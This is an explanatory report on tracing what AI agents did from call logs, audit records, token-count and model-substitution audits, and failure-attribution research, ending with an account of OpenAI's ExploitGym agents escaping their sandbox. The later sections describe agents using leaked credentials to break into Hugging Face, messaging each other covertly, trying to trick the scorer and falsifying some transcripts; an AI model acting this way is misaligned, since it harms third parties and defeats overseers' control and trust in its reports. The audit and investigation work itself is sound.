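In a brief test, Nguyen and Husain changed the log's identity, model, time, tool and argument hash, and forged a signature. The verification step caught each change at the right entry, but it didn't catch deletions from the end because nothing recorded how long the chain should be. They acknowledge that someone with the signing key could write an entire alternative history. The organisation itself has that key, so the log only protects against tampering by others. They suggest independent witnesses or an outside record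 of the hashes, but didn't build either.

The paper's headline result is about blocking attacks, so it provides little evidence about the log, which doesn't block any. In a simulation with 14 kinds of attack, the share of attempts that failed rose from 43% to 84% with all the checks switched on. Nguyen and Husain ran three of the attacks only in some configurations and inferred the other results by reasoning. For the 11 attacks they ran in every configuration, the share rose from 40% to 80%. A panel of five AI models judged the outcomes, and four of them were also among the models being tested.

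One of those checks is relevant to the "model" field in the log. When the researchers secretly replaced an agent's model, every attempt succeeded without the check, and every attempt failed once the checkpoint compared the running model with the approved one. But in the version they released, the comparison relies on a report from the machine that runs the agent. An attacker who controls that machine can make it report the approved model while running another.

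### A proposed standard for agent records

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) develops technical standards for the internet. In a draft submitted to it, Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, propose that everyone involved in an agent's work should record their own part. They published the first version in May as *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* and revised it in September. The draft has four types of record, which could apply to the lease as follows:

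| Record type | What it captures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Prompts, responses, approvals and refusals | The manager asks for a tidy-up |
| Delegation | Who gave authority to whom, and its limits | The orchestrating agent assigns the finance folder to the sub-agent |
| Authorization transition | Changes in what an agent may do | A person approves the deletion, which gives the sub-agent permission |
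| Action | What happened where the action took effect | The storage system deletes the lease |

A shared identifier links the records, and an auditor could use them to work out what the sub-agent had permission to do at any moment. Bedrock's log, by contrast, has no field for an approval. The storage system would also record the request it received rather than the agent's description of it. If the sub-agent falsely reported deleting an old draft, the two records would disagree.

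An auditing service signs the records with its own key, then registers them with a transparency log, which accepts additions but not changes and returns a receipt for each record. Kühlewind and Birkholz want the auditing service to be independent of the user, the agent and the tools. Like the hash that the auditor held in the earlier example, the receipt prevents the company from later denying that the record existed or altering it unnoticed. To protect private conversations, the service can register only a hash and store the text elsewhere.

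A receipt doesn't guarantee that a record is true, so the draft also allows for attestation, which is evidence of what software produced the record and how that software was configured at the time.

The September version adds an option for each agent to have its own record store. According to the draft, this option requires more trust in whoever operates the agent. The draft's stated limitations include services that refuse to record what happened and collusion among all the parties. If the storage company runs the agents, the storage system and the record store, collusion would need only one dishonest organisation. An outside auditing service would make such collusion harder.

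Nobody has reported testing the draft's design, and its field names are placeholders. In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind, Birkholz and Pam Dingle of Microsoft requested a meeting session aimed at forming a working group on the subject, but the IETF declined on 6 July 2026. The architecture remains a two-person proposal that the IETF has not adopted.

### Whether the provider counts tokens correctly

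A company that compares its log with its bill is comparing two records from the same provider. If AWS counted too many tokens and used that count in both, log coverage would still be 100%. A provider that charges by the token has an incentive to overreport usage, and several research groups have looked for ways to detect it.

Hidden reasoning tokens are the hardest to check. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the provider may charge for all of it while showing the customer only a summary. *Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines three methods that other researchers proposed in 2025 for auditing token counts. It tests whether a dishonest provider that knows how each method works could overstate its counts without detection.

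| Method | What the auditor checks | Overstatement that escaped detection |
|---|---|---|
| CoIn | Whether blocks of hidden reasoning fit the answer | 1,469% on average |
| PALACE | Whether the count fits a prediction from the prompt and answer | 247% on average, if the provider supplied the auditor's training data |
| Statistical audit | Whether counts for visible reasoning look right over many requests | 50.85% in total over 1,000 requests |

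In CoIn, the provider divides the hidden reasoning into blocks of 256 tokens and commits to them with hashes, and a trusted third party examines a sample. As with a false entry in a hash chain, the hashes prevent the provider from changing the text later but don't show that the model produced it. Hoque and colleagues achieved an overstatement that would turn an honest bill of $100 into one of about $1,569.

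PALACE doesn't need access to the reasoning, but a short answer can follow from long or short reasoning, so the auditor has to accept a wide range of counts. When the provider could influence only the answer and not the training data, one approach raised the auditor's prediction by about 30%.

The statistical audit has more evidence to use because the customer can see the reasoning, but the same text can often be split into tokens in more than one way, so the text alone doesn't determine the count. The audit accumulates evidence over many requests, and an acceptable result for the whole set doesn't mean each count is right. This matters to a company that uses the counts to calculate the cost of a single run.

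Hoque and colleagues found that an auditor could do better by choosing its scoring model only after the provider had committed to its text. In CoIn, this cut the share of invented reasoning that passed from 73% to at most 28%. They didn't find that any real provider cheats in these ways, and they don't claim that a reliable audit is impossible.

A stronger remedy would have protected hardware count the tokens and sign a receipt. For hidden reasoning, the receipt would also have to cover the computation that generated the tokens, or the provider could get a valid count for invented text. Cryptographic proofs of the computation, or a third party that repeats it, could serve the same purpose. Hoque and colleagues discuss these remedies but didn't build them.

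A provider could also count usage correctly but make the model write more than needed. In *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that once a hidden instruction has told a model to write at length, further instructions to do so add much less. Their audit therefore sends each of 20 questions twice, once unchanged and once with a request for a longer answer. If the request makes little difference, the provider may already be lengthening the answers.

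The paper's "detection rate" of 85.1% is an average over shares of manipulated requests from 0% to 100%, not the chance of catching a particular provider. With 50 questions, it rose to 94.4%. The false alarm rate averaged under 2% but reached 7.3% for one model given an ordinary instruction to be helpful.

The audit flagged 7 of 15 real services that offered OpenAI's models. Chen and colleagues don't consider this conclusive, and six of the seven only just reached the threshold. The audit flagged none of the four services that advertised the older GPT-4o mini, so the result may partly reflect how newer models respond to requests for length. But services that advertised the same newer model got different results, which the model alone can't easily explain.

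### Whether the provider ran the model it named

If a provider secretly ran a cheaper model than the one named in the log, the storage company might blame the wrong model for requesting the deletion. It could also test the model it had paid for, find that this model never asked to delete signed documents, and wrongly conclude that the log's record of the request was false.

The clearest signs of substitution appear among companies that resell access to other companies' models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examines "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to match the official ones' output. Chen and colleagues cite research that traced 17 of these services to 187 academic papers. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026) classified 275 responses per model from each of several commercial gateways. For one model on one gateway, only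 13% of the responses appeared to come from the model the gateway claimed. Most gateways charged roughly what the researchers expected, but two bills were off by 7.6% and 62.8%.

A customer usually has only the text of the responses as evidence of which model produced them. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) compared ways to detect whether a provider has substituted a different model, from asking the model what it is to checking the probabilities it assigned to each token. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) reports that methods relying only on a model's output or style often fail against realistic substitution, because related models can behave very similarly, and proposes using summaries of the model's reasoning instead.

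Tests can also wrongly flag an honest provider. *AgentProv* (2026) points out that a provider's own standing instructions can change a model's wording enough for a text-based test to report a different model. Earlier research flagged 11 of 31 commercial services for Meta's Llama models, but differences in output don't prove fraud. *AgentProv* compares which tools a model chooses rather than its wording, which suits agents well, and it detected the difference in all 630 pairs of model versions tested.

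The number of test questions an audit needs depends on how often the provider uses a substitute model and how easy the substitute is to recognise. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) estimates this number as ln(1/δ)/(εq), where ε is the share of requests that go to the substitute, q is the chance that one question reveals it, and δ is the acceptable chance of missing it. In one experiment, the substitute was a compressed version of the same small model, and the best type of question had a q of 0.42. If the provider sent 10% of requests to the substitute and the auditor accepted a 5% chance of missing it, the audit would need about 72 questions of this type. Another type of question had a q of only 0.06, barely above the rate of false alarms.

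*API-TAIL* (2026) sends 200 questions, which costs less than $0.16 in API charges. Its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 honest services. When 10% of the responses came from a substitute, it had at least a 69% chance of detecting this in 13 of 16 settings.

An audit like this can show that a service sometimes runs another model, but not which calls were affected. If the provider switched models on a random 10% of calls, about four of the finance sub-agent's 40 calls would have gone to the other model. The audit couldn't establish whether the request to delete the lease was one of them.

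## What the call log shows about what an agent did

If the finance sub-agent's log entries are genuine and complete, and the provider ran the model it named, the investigator can see from the log that the model issued a request to delete the lease. But the request doesn't prove that the lease was deleted, and it explains little about why the model issued it or who should be held accountable.

### One deletion in three records

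At 02:17:41, the finance sub-agent's software calls Bedrock, and the model responds with a request to use the delete tool on one named file, the lease. The request has its own identifier. The input to the software's next call, eight seconds later, repeats the conversation and adds a tool result. This result has the same identifier and states that the software removed the file.

Both log entries could be accurate and the lease could still exist. Bedrock received nothing from the sub-agent between the two calls, so it has no record of what the software did in those eight seconds. Any of these events could produce the same pair of entries:

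- The software sent the command, and the storage service deleted the lease.
- The software was in a test mode that reports success without doing anything.
- Another program had already deleted the lease. Some storage services report success when asked to delete a file that doesn't exist.
- The storage service hid the lease but kept an earlier version, which the company can restore.
- The software looked in the wrong folder and deleted another file with the same name.

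The opposite mistake is also possible. If the software deleted the lease and then crashed, it would make no further call, and the log would end with an unanswered request, just as if the software had refused it.

The storage service's own log can settle most of this, because that service carries out the deletion. If the company keeps its files in S3, CloudTrail can provide this log, but AWS classes operations on S3 objects as data events, which CloudTrail doesn't log by default. With the default settings, the company would have a record that the sub-agent called the model but no record of the deletion.

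When a tool runs on the provider's servers, the provider records the result itself. If Anthropic's servers run code that the model wrote, Anthropic's record would be good evidence that the code deleted a file in Anthropic's temporary workspace. It would be weaker evidence about the lease, because Anthropic would know only that the code sent a command to the company's storage and received a reply.

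This helps Bedrock customers less than they might expect. AWS-run tools are available only through `bedrock-mantle`, the endpoint without an invocation log. AWS can also host the whole agent through Agents for Amazon Bedrock, but CloudTrail treats calls to these agents as data events too. A customer who hasn't turned on the right category may have no CloudTrail record of the calls.

### Matching the records

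An AWS customer can combine three sources. CloudTrail records who called the model, the invocation log records the prompts and responses, and the agent's own telemetry, such as an OpenTelemetry trace, records the order of the steps and the tools that the software ran.

AWS warns that entries in CloudTrail log files don't appear in any specific order, and the timestamps in its examples are precise only to the second. An investigator can sort the events by time, but can't tell which of two calls in the same second came first.

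The right way to match the records depends on the question:

| Question | Records to match | What to match them by |
|---|---|---|
| Who made this model call, and from where? | Invocation log and CloudTrail | Request identifier |
| What result did the software report? | One model call and the next | Identifier of the tool request |
| Where in the run did this call come? | Invocation log and trace | Request identifier if the trace has it, otherwise session and time |
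| Did the software run the tool? | Invocation log and trace | Identifier of the tool request if the trace has it, otherwise session and time |
| Did the storage service delete the file? | Trace or invocation log, and storage log | File name, session and time |

The last match is the hardest because the storage service gives the deletion a new request identifier, unrelated to Bedrock's. The file name helps if the model's request named a single file. If the request was for every finance file older than five years, the lease's name may not appear in it, and the investigator has to rely on the session and the time.

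Suppose the company's old clean-up script uses the same role and session as the delete tool, and deletes an average of six files a minute at random moments. The investigator looks for deletions in the ten seconds after the model's request. The script would make an average of one deletion in that window, so the chance that it makes at least one is 1 − e⁻¹, or about 63%. A deletion in that window would therefore be weak evidence against the sub-agent.

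Matching by time also fails if the software queues deletions and runs them an hour later, or if the clocks on two machines are out of sync. If two sub-agents share a session and both are deleting files, it can be impossible to tell which one deleted a particular file.

The company can avoid most of these problems if the delete tool also uses a role session named after the run, so that the storage log identifies the run directly. The software can also save the request identifier that S3 returns with each response, so that the trace can be matched exactly to the storage log.

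### Finding the step that went wrong

Even after matching all the records, the investigator may not know which step to blame. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that an agent can fail without an error message, and that the effects of an early bad decision may not be visible until many steps later. In the tidy-up, the deletion request is easy to find, but the mistake could be in the orchestrating agent's instructions or in the file list.

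Researchers call this problem failure attribution. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines a "decisive error" as a mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. If a run has several, the paper attributes the failure to the earliest one. Its benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failed attempts by 127 systems of cooperating agents to answer questions that required web searches, files and other tools.

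Three experts labelled the agent and step at fault in each failure. They spent about 84 hours, or roughly 27 minutes per failure, and each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels before they discussed them. The researchers then tested whether a language model, mainly GPT-4o, could find the same agent and step from the log. In one method, the model read the whole log at once. In another, it read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake it found.

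The paper's headline accuracies, 53.5% for finding the agent and 14.2% for finding the step, come from different methods. Reading the whole log was best for finding the agent but did worse than random guessing at finding the step. The best method for finding the step was to read the log one step at a time, which was much worse for finding the agent.

Accuracy also fell as the logs grew longer. In logs of 93 to 130 steps, every method's accuracy at identifying the step where the error occurred was close to zero. The methods were more useful for narrowing the search. In one mature system, a model that read the whole log came within five steps of the error in 43.1% of failures. The methods also correctly identified the agent that most often caused failures in that system, though they were unreliable on single runs. That could help a company decide which agents to fix first.

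Who&When's logs contain what the agents wrote but not what they received. According to *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), this makes reliable attribution impossible in at least 21% of the benchmark's cases. Chen, Wang and colleagues built another benchmark, TraceElephant, by placing software between the agents and their models to capture every request and response, much as a gateway does. It contains records of 220 failures from three systems, and the agents' configurations and code.

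An agent that searched the trace for relevant passages was the best of the methods that did not re-run anything. The table shows how its accuracy depended on the records available, with the Who&When results for comparison.

| Test | What the judge could use | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, random guess | Nothing | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| Who&When, whole log at once | Outputs | 53.5% | 8.7% |
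| Who&When, one step at a time | Outputs | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| TraceElephant, search | Outputs | 54% | 17% |
| TraceElephant, search | Inputs and outputs | 57% | 23% |
| TraceElephant, search | Inputs, outputs, configurations and code | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| TraceElephant, search and re-running | The same, plus a working copy of the system | 66.7% | 33.3% |

The Who&When figures average tests in which the judge was given the right answer to the agents' task and tests in which it wasn't. The TraceElephant figures come only from tests in which the judges had the answer. When they had the full records but not the answer, their accuracy fell to 59.1% for identifying the agent at fault and 26.1% for identifying the step where the error occurred.

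The row with inputs and outputs is probably the closest to Bedrock's invocation log. It suggests that a company should log prompts as well as responses, and keep each agent's configuration and code from the time of the run. But even with all the information in the table, the best method picked the wrong step two times out of three. The human experts didn't always agree either. On a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is chance, their first labels scored 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step.

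Some newer methods do better. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has a separate language model read the trace, then examines that model's activations at each step. The raw activations at the root-cause step looked much like those at other steps, so the researchers trained a second system on 1,044 successful and 1,496 failed runs to tell them apart. On all four benchmarks, its first choice of step was correct more often than that of any other method they tested. It beat the best earlier method by 5.65 and 9.19 percentage points on the two parts of Who&When. The investigator could use a method like this on logged text, without access to the internals of the agent's own model, but should treat its choice as a lead to check.

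### Testing a cause by changing it

A transcript can show that something came before a failure without showing that it caused the failure. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that researchers who blame something in an agent's history should return the agent to the same state, change only that thing, and let it continue. Among 41 papers on agent failures, one AI reviewer found only one that restored a working intermediate state and continued the same agent, and another found only three.

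Counting how often something appears in failed runs can mislead if it is just as common in other runs. In ActBench, a set of agent safety tests, 84.9% of successful attacks reached the agent through a response from an outside service, but 84.6% of all the tests the researchers could classify used that route. After adjusting for other differences, they found no clear effect of the route. The storage company could make the same mistake if it blamed the delete tool because most of its failed runs had used it, when most of its successful runs had used it too.

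Some researchers change a run to see what happens. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, Who&When Pro, a successor to Who&When, replays the beginning of a run exactly and then inserts one error. This produced 12,326 examples with a known error, although inserted errors may differ from those that agents make on their own.

A run is hard to restore exactly. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated task, restored them and compared what followed with the original run. With a 5% chance that a tool would fail, 9 of the 24 restored runs diverged from the original, and with a 20% chance, 20 did. Copies of the same state always agreed with one another, so comparing only the copies would not have revealed the divergence.

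The saved states had left out the random number generator's position, and restoring it removed every difference. The test used a fixed script instead of a model, and the task's final result was the same each time. The test therefore shows how a replay can go wrong, but not how often this would change a real agent's behaviour.

### When two measures of cause disagree

Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, asks what an operator would have to record before anyone could work out which step caused a decision. The paper shows that even a perfect replay can give a misleading answer, using a chain of four steps that each have the value 0 or 1:

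1. An irrelevant step has no effect on anything.
2. A retrieval fetches some information.
3. Another irrelevant step has no effect on anything.
4. A tool call copies the retrieval's value 90% of the time and takes the opposite value otherwise.

The outcome is the average of the retrieval and tool-call values. In Mahale's example run, both are 1, so the outcome is 1. To measure a step's effect, the analyst reruns that step with a random choice and calculates how much the average outcome changes. Later steps can either make new random choices or reuse the random draws from the original run.

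| Step | Effect with new random choices | Effect with the original random draws |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant step before the retrieval | −0.50 | 0 |
| Retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Irrelevant step after the retrieval | −0.05 | 0 |
| Tool call | −0.05 | −0.05 |

With new random choices, the irrelevant opening step appears to matter as much as the retrieval. Repeating the opening step also redraws the retrieval's random choice, so the average outcome falls to 0.5 in both cases. Mahale proves that this happens on every run of the chain, which means more repetitions wouldn't help.

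Keeping the original random draws solves this problem, but a step that affects the outcome can then have a measured effect of zero. In about one run in ten, the tool call takes the opposite value to the retrieval. The outcome is then (1 + 0)/2 or (0 + 1)/2, both of which equal 0.5, so the retrieval's measured effect is zero. If the analyst instead holds the tool call fixed, changing the retrieval does change the outcome.

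Mahale also compares this measure with an earlier rule that identifies the last step with a clear effect on the outcome. In 60 runs, the earlier rule always picked out the tool call, while the new measure picked out the retrieval in 52. Mahale doesn't consider either wrong, because the earlier rule identifies the point at which the outcome became inevitable and the new measure identifies the step that made the difference. For the lease, the first could be the deletion request and the second the search that wrongly listed the lease as a duplicate. An investigator should say which of the two they were looking for.

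Mahale published a plan for the paper's main experiment but didn't run it, because no suitable live system was available. The experiment would have tested whether features of an ordinary trace, such as how long a step took or how much text it produced, can be used to identify the steps that affected a decision. The results so far come from small artificial examples, and nobody knows how often these problems occur in real agent runs.

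Mahale's appendix lists what a record needs for this kind of replay. Bedrock's invocation log has only some of it:

| Needed for replay | In Bedrock's invocation log? |
|---|---|
| Run identifier and order of steps | Only if the caller supplies labels, though the times suggest an order |
| Input and output of every step | For model calls, but not for tool executions |
| Source of each random choice | No |
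| Probabilities of the words the model could have chosen | No |
| Exact model, software and hardware | Only a model identifier |
| Which tools are safe to run again | No |
| What the tools read, and when | Only what the operator's software sent to the model |

According to Mahale, recording the source of each random choice adds no overhead if developers plan for it, but they can't add it afterwards. An operator that rents its model may be unable to record these sources, because the random choices happen on the provider's servers.

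### Why the model asked

The call log does allow a simpler test. The investigator can resend the logged prompt to the same model, with the delete tool disconnected, and see whether it generates the delete call again. They can then correct the line that lists the lease as a duplicate and repeat the test. If the model generates the call in 18 of 20 attempts with the original line and in only one of 20 with the corrected line, that would be good evidence that the line mattered.

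A single attempt isn't enough, because the same prompt can produce different responses, even at temperature zero, a setting meant to make a model always choose its most likely word. Mahale cites a test in which 1,000 attempts at this setting with one prompt produced 80 different responses, which were identical for the first 102 tokens and then diverged. The changing load on the server affected how it grouped requests, which changed the exact results of its calculations.

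If none of 20 attempts produces a deletion request, the true rate could still be as high as about 14% (at 95% confidence), so the original request could have been a rare output. The provider may also have updated the model since that night, so the test is most useful soon after the event, while the same version is still available.

The investigator should also keep every passage in its original place in the prompt. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment in which researchers took wrong statements from a model's own reasoning and presented them, word for word, as coming from a user, a tool or a memory. The rate at which models explicitly corrected the statements rose by 23 to 93 percentage points. A replay could therefore be misleading if the log recorded the text but not its source.

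Hidden reasoning limits this work further. If the provider shows only a summary of the model's reasoning, the log lacks the text that came just before the request. The token count can show that text is missing, but not what it was about. For example, an entry with 2,000 output tokens and only 85 tokens of visible text probably includes a lot of hidden reasoning. If an earlier passage of reasoning is encrypted, the investigator may be able to resend it but can't read it or test the effect of changing one line.

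Even the model's full reasoning wouldn't settle the question. It might contain the sentence "the lease is a duplicate, so I can delete it", but that sentence is also model output, and the model might have generated the deletion request without it. The investigator would still need to change the file list and repeat the call.

### Who is responsible

In failure attribution, the "responsible" agent is the one that took the decisive step. This is a technical label that depends on how "decisive" is defined. For example, the orchestrating agent might fail to tell the finance sub-agent to spare signed documents. The sub-agent then puts the lease on a deletion list, the orchestrating agent overlooks the lease when it is supposed to check the list, and the sub-agent requests the deletion.

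Three different readings of the same log could all be correct. Zhang and colleagues choose the earliest decisive error, so they would blame the instructions if correcting them would have saved the lease. In TraceElephant, Chen and colleagues would blame the failed check, because the run could still recover until then. The rule that selects the last step with a clear effect might point to the deletion request.

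None of them identifies the person or organisation that should answer for the loss. The log doesn't show whether the manager had authority to order the tidy-up, whether the sub-agent's owner had tested it properly, or what the company had promised the landlord. A `responsible` label shows whom the company named before the run, but not whether it chose the right person.

### Showing that something didn't happen

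Suppose the finance department also can't find an insurance policy, and a search of the log finds no request to delete it. The missing request could clear the agents, but only if the log would have recorded one.

The investigator can make a fairly strong case about the finance sub-agent alone. If CloudTrail has 40 calls from its session and the invocation log has the same 40, the log is probably complete for that session. If the sub-agent never shortened its conversation, its last prompt also repeats all its earlier requests, so the investigator can check the other entries against it. They should look for broad requests as well as the policy's name, because a request to delete everything older than five years could have included the policy without naming it.

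It is much harder to show that no agent in the company asked for the deletion. The search covers only the accounts and providers in the trail, and several ordinary settings can leave gaps:

- AWS suggests keeping records of model calls for 30 to 90 days. If the department first misses the policy after four months, the entries may have expired.
- AWS also recommends removing sensitive data before it reaches the log, which could remove the file name the investigator is searching for.
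- For traces, AWS advises customers to capture every security-critical operation but only a sample of routine ones. If the company classed file clean-up as routine, a missing trace entry means little.

The storage log is better evidence here too. If it covers the whole period and shows that the clean-up script deleted the policy, the investigator doesn't need to rule out each agent.

The table below sorts the main claims by how well call logs alone can establish them, assuming that the entries are genuine and include the full text of each logged call. "Supported" means that the log provides evidence for the claim but does not rule out a realistic alternative.

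| Claim | From call logs alone | What would help settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The finance sub-agent's credential made the call | Established | |
| The prompt listed the lease as a duplicate | Established | |
| The model asked for the lease's deletion | Established | |
| The operator's software reported success | Established | |
| The software sent the deletion command | Supported | A trace of the tool's execution |
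| The storage service deleted the lease | Supported | The storage log |
| This run deleted the lease, and the clean-up script didn't | Supported | A storage log that identifies the run |
| The wrong file list led the model to ask | Not established | Repeated calls with and without the error |
| One particular step caused the failure | Not established | Replays from a saved state, with a stated definition of cause |
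| A particular person or organisation is responsible | Not established | The company's rules, approvals and contracts |
| No logged call asked to delete the insurance policy | Established | |
| The finance sub-agent never asked to delete it | Supported | A matching call count from CloudTrail and a trace of the run |
| No agent in the company deleted it | Not established | A complete storage log |

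## How harm seen from outside is traced back to a run

The investigator of the missing lease works inside the storage company and can search for the run identifier that the company's software attached. Someone outside the company has to start from the damage and work back to the run. Suppose the finance sub-agent had flooded a supplier's website with requests instead of deleting a file. The supplier's logs would have the time of each request, the network address it came from and perhaps an account name. They wouldn't contain `tidy-0914`, because the storage company's software sends its labels to the model provider, not to the websites its tools visit.

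The supplier could look up who operates the network address, which would often be a cloud company. The cloud company would know which customer was using the address, and the customer might know which of its programs was running at the time. Both would have to be willing to answer. If the agent had logged in with somebody else's password, or sent its traffic through a third company's machine, the supplier would start by asking the wrong person or company.

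### Nine days from the break-in to OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. The agents ran in a sandbox that OpenAI had tried to isolate from the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents escaped the sandbox and broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July.

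Hugging Face detected the intrusion and made it public on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the attack to an autonomous agent system and described how the company had reconstructed the events from a log of more than 17,000 recorded actions. The company didn't know which model had powered the agents, or even whether it was hosted or open-weight. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, so if the agents used one, there might have been no provider with a log to search.

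Most of the accounts and machines that Hugging Face could see belonged to other people, so anyone who assumed an account's owner was the attacker would have blamed another victim. The agents had used credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed on the internet, relayed traffic through a third party's application, and stored files in a stranger's account on an outside storage platform, which OpenAI calls Organization 1.

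On 17 July OpenAI, as a customer of Hugging Face, asked whether the intrusion had affected its data. Neither company knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible. On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems. Its staff linked the activity to an ExploitGym run but still saw no connection with Hugging Face.

The connection emerged on 20 July. OpenAI found credentials for Hugging Face among the files that the agents had left in the Organization 1 account, and contacted Hugging Face again so that it could replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because the attacker had taken them. Willison, a programmer who compiled a timeline from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, highlights this detail.

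Matching credentials alone would have been fairly weak evidence, because two unrelated intruders can steal the same password. But Hugging Face had also found the same Organization 1 account and the hostname of OpenAI's Artifactory server, which supplied software packages to the agents. All three matches would be hard to explain if OpenAI's agents were not involved. OpenAI (2026) publicly attributed the attack to its own models the next day.

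These matches depended on traces the agents had left in places that one company or the other could examine, and none involved a run identifier or a record of a model call. Making the connection took nine days from the first break-in, four from Hugging Face's disclosure, and only about one from the alert at OpenAI, so most of the delay came before OpenAI had started to investigate that alert.

OpenAI had received earlier warnings. On 27 June an alert led its staff to an ExploitGym evaluation whose agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages, and the on-call staff advised that the evaluation could continue. On 5 July a second alert led staff to a serious compromise of the Artifactory server. OpenAI took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials, then resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet understand how significant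 the messages were. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered a response sooner.

Attribution can also go wrong after the main culprit is known. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that on 30 July Hugging Face corrected what it had published about third parties. Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes a summary in which Hugging Face clarifies that OpenAI ran the evaluation on its own infrastructure and that ExploitGym's maintainers had no part in operating it. Without that clarification, a reader could easily assume that the people who wrote the test had also run it.

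### Access that came to light later

OpenAI's agents had also used accounts on other services, and this took longer to become public. On 28 July, OpenAI reported that the agents had accessed four accounts on four services during the Hugging Face incident and a few more during other evaluations. The agents had been using the Organization 1 account since 9 July, 19 days earlier. The owner of such an account may not notice, since a login with a valid password looks much like ordinary use.

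In its August report, OpenAI disclosed that on 13 May, before the July intrusion, an agent in a training run had used an exposed Hugging Face credential to look for a file. On 26 May, other agents used six such credentials in requests to create a repository on the site. OpenAI has no evidence that the 26 May requests were connected with the July intrusion.

These two episodes took about three months to appear in a public report, but OpenAI knew of some related behaviour sooner. Around 26 May, an internal team had noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to. How long a victim waits for an explanation therefore depends on how quickly the operator discovers what happened and what it does with its findings.

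### From the company to the runs

By 21 July it was clear that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. But the company had launched tens of thousands of agents in its ExploitGym experiments, and someone still had to find the ones involved in the attack and work out what they had done.

OpenAI invited three outside researchers to examine the agents' behaviour: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates the capabilities and risks of AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's premises over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board to exchange over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

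OpenAI had meant to keep these agents isolated, but they had found that they could leave messages for each other on the Artifactory server. Many were looking for a way to cheat because their tasks were impossible. When the attack began, 533 agents had been active on this message board for at least four hours, and over 90% of them quickly joined the attack. The researchers attribute about 95% of the agents in the attack to an internal research model and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to customers.

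The transcripts changed the explanation of the attack as well as the number of participants. In July, OpenAI had described models going to extreme lengths to obtain the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could trick it. Many of the agents already believed that their tasks had no legitimate solution. Hugging Face could have inferred an attempt to cheat from what the agents took, but it would have needed their reasoning to tell which of these two motives they had.

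The researchers found the relevant runs by searching the text of their transcripts. For the first two visits, OpenAI selected about 285 transcripts that contained signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. For the third, it searched for the address of the message board and found 1,196 transcripts. The two sets overlapped and together contained about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long.

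To estimate how much they were missing, the researchers took a random sample of 100 messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. But parts of many transcripts were missing, so the collection contained a bit over 90% of that activity. This is similar to comparing a log with a bill, with the message board as the independent record.

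The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, and OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct these with the time and computing power available. The researchers estimated them and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. The agents also chose their own names, and the researchers at first took "PHASEONE" for a stage of a project, learning only on their third visit that it was an agent's name.

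### Limits of the outside investigation

OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July. The researchers and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, none of which covered the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or the quality of its own investigation. The researchers didn't try to confirm the claims in OpenAI's report, so their work doesn't independently establish how the company found the link on 20 July. OpenAI separately hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate its key findings.

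The researchers could ask for data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also couldn't run new tests on the main model involved, because OpenAI had cut off access to it. About 7% of the transcripts contained small falsifications by the agents, and the researchers may have missed subtler ones.

There was more text than anyone could read in six days, so the researchers delegated most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis and made some serious mistakes. One overlooked a large amount of data while drafting a chart, and another made up differences between two sets of transcripts. The researchers saw no sign that the agents lied to them, but aren't confident they would have noticed.

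OpenAI also had the right to remove any non-public information from the published findings, apart from a general description of the scope and terms of the work. It allowed only 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning in the published findings, while the researchers' private report had over 100. Wijk and colleagues say that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it, but readers cannot check this.

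The researchers took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They acknowledge that they considered how their report might affect companies' willingness to invite outsiders after future incidents, and that this influenced some of the wording and redactions, but they stand by their conclusions.

### What run-level records could have changed

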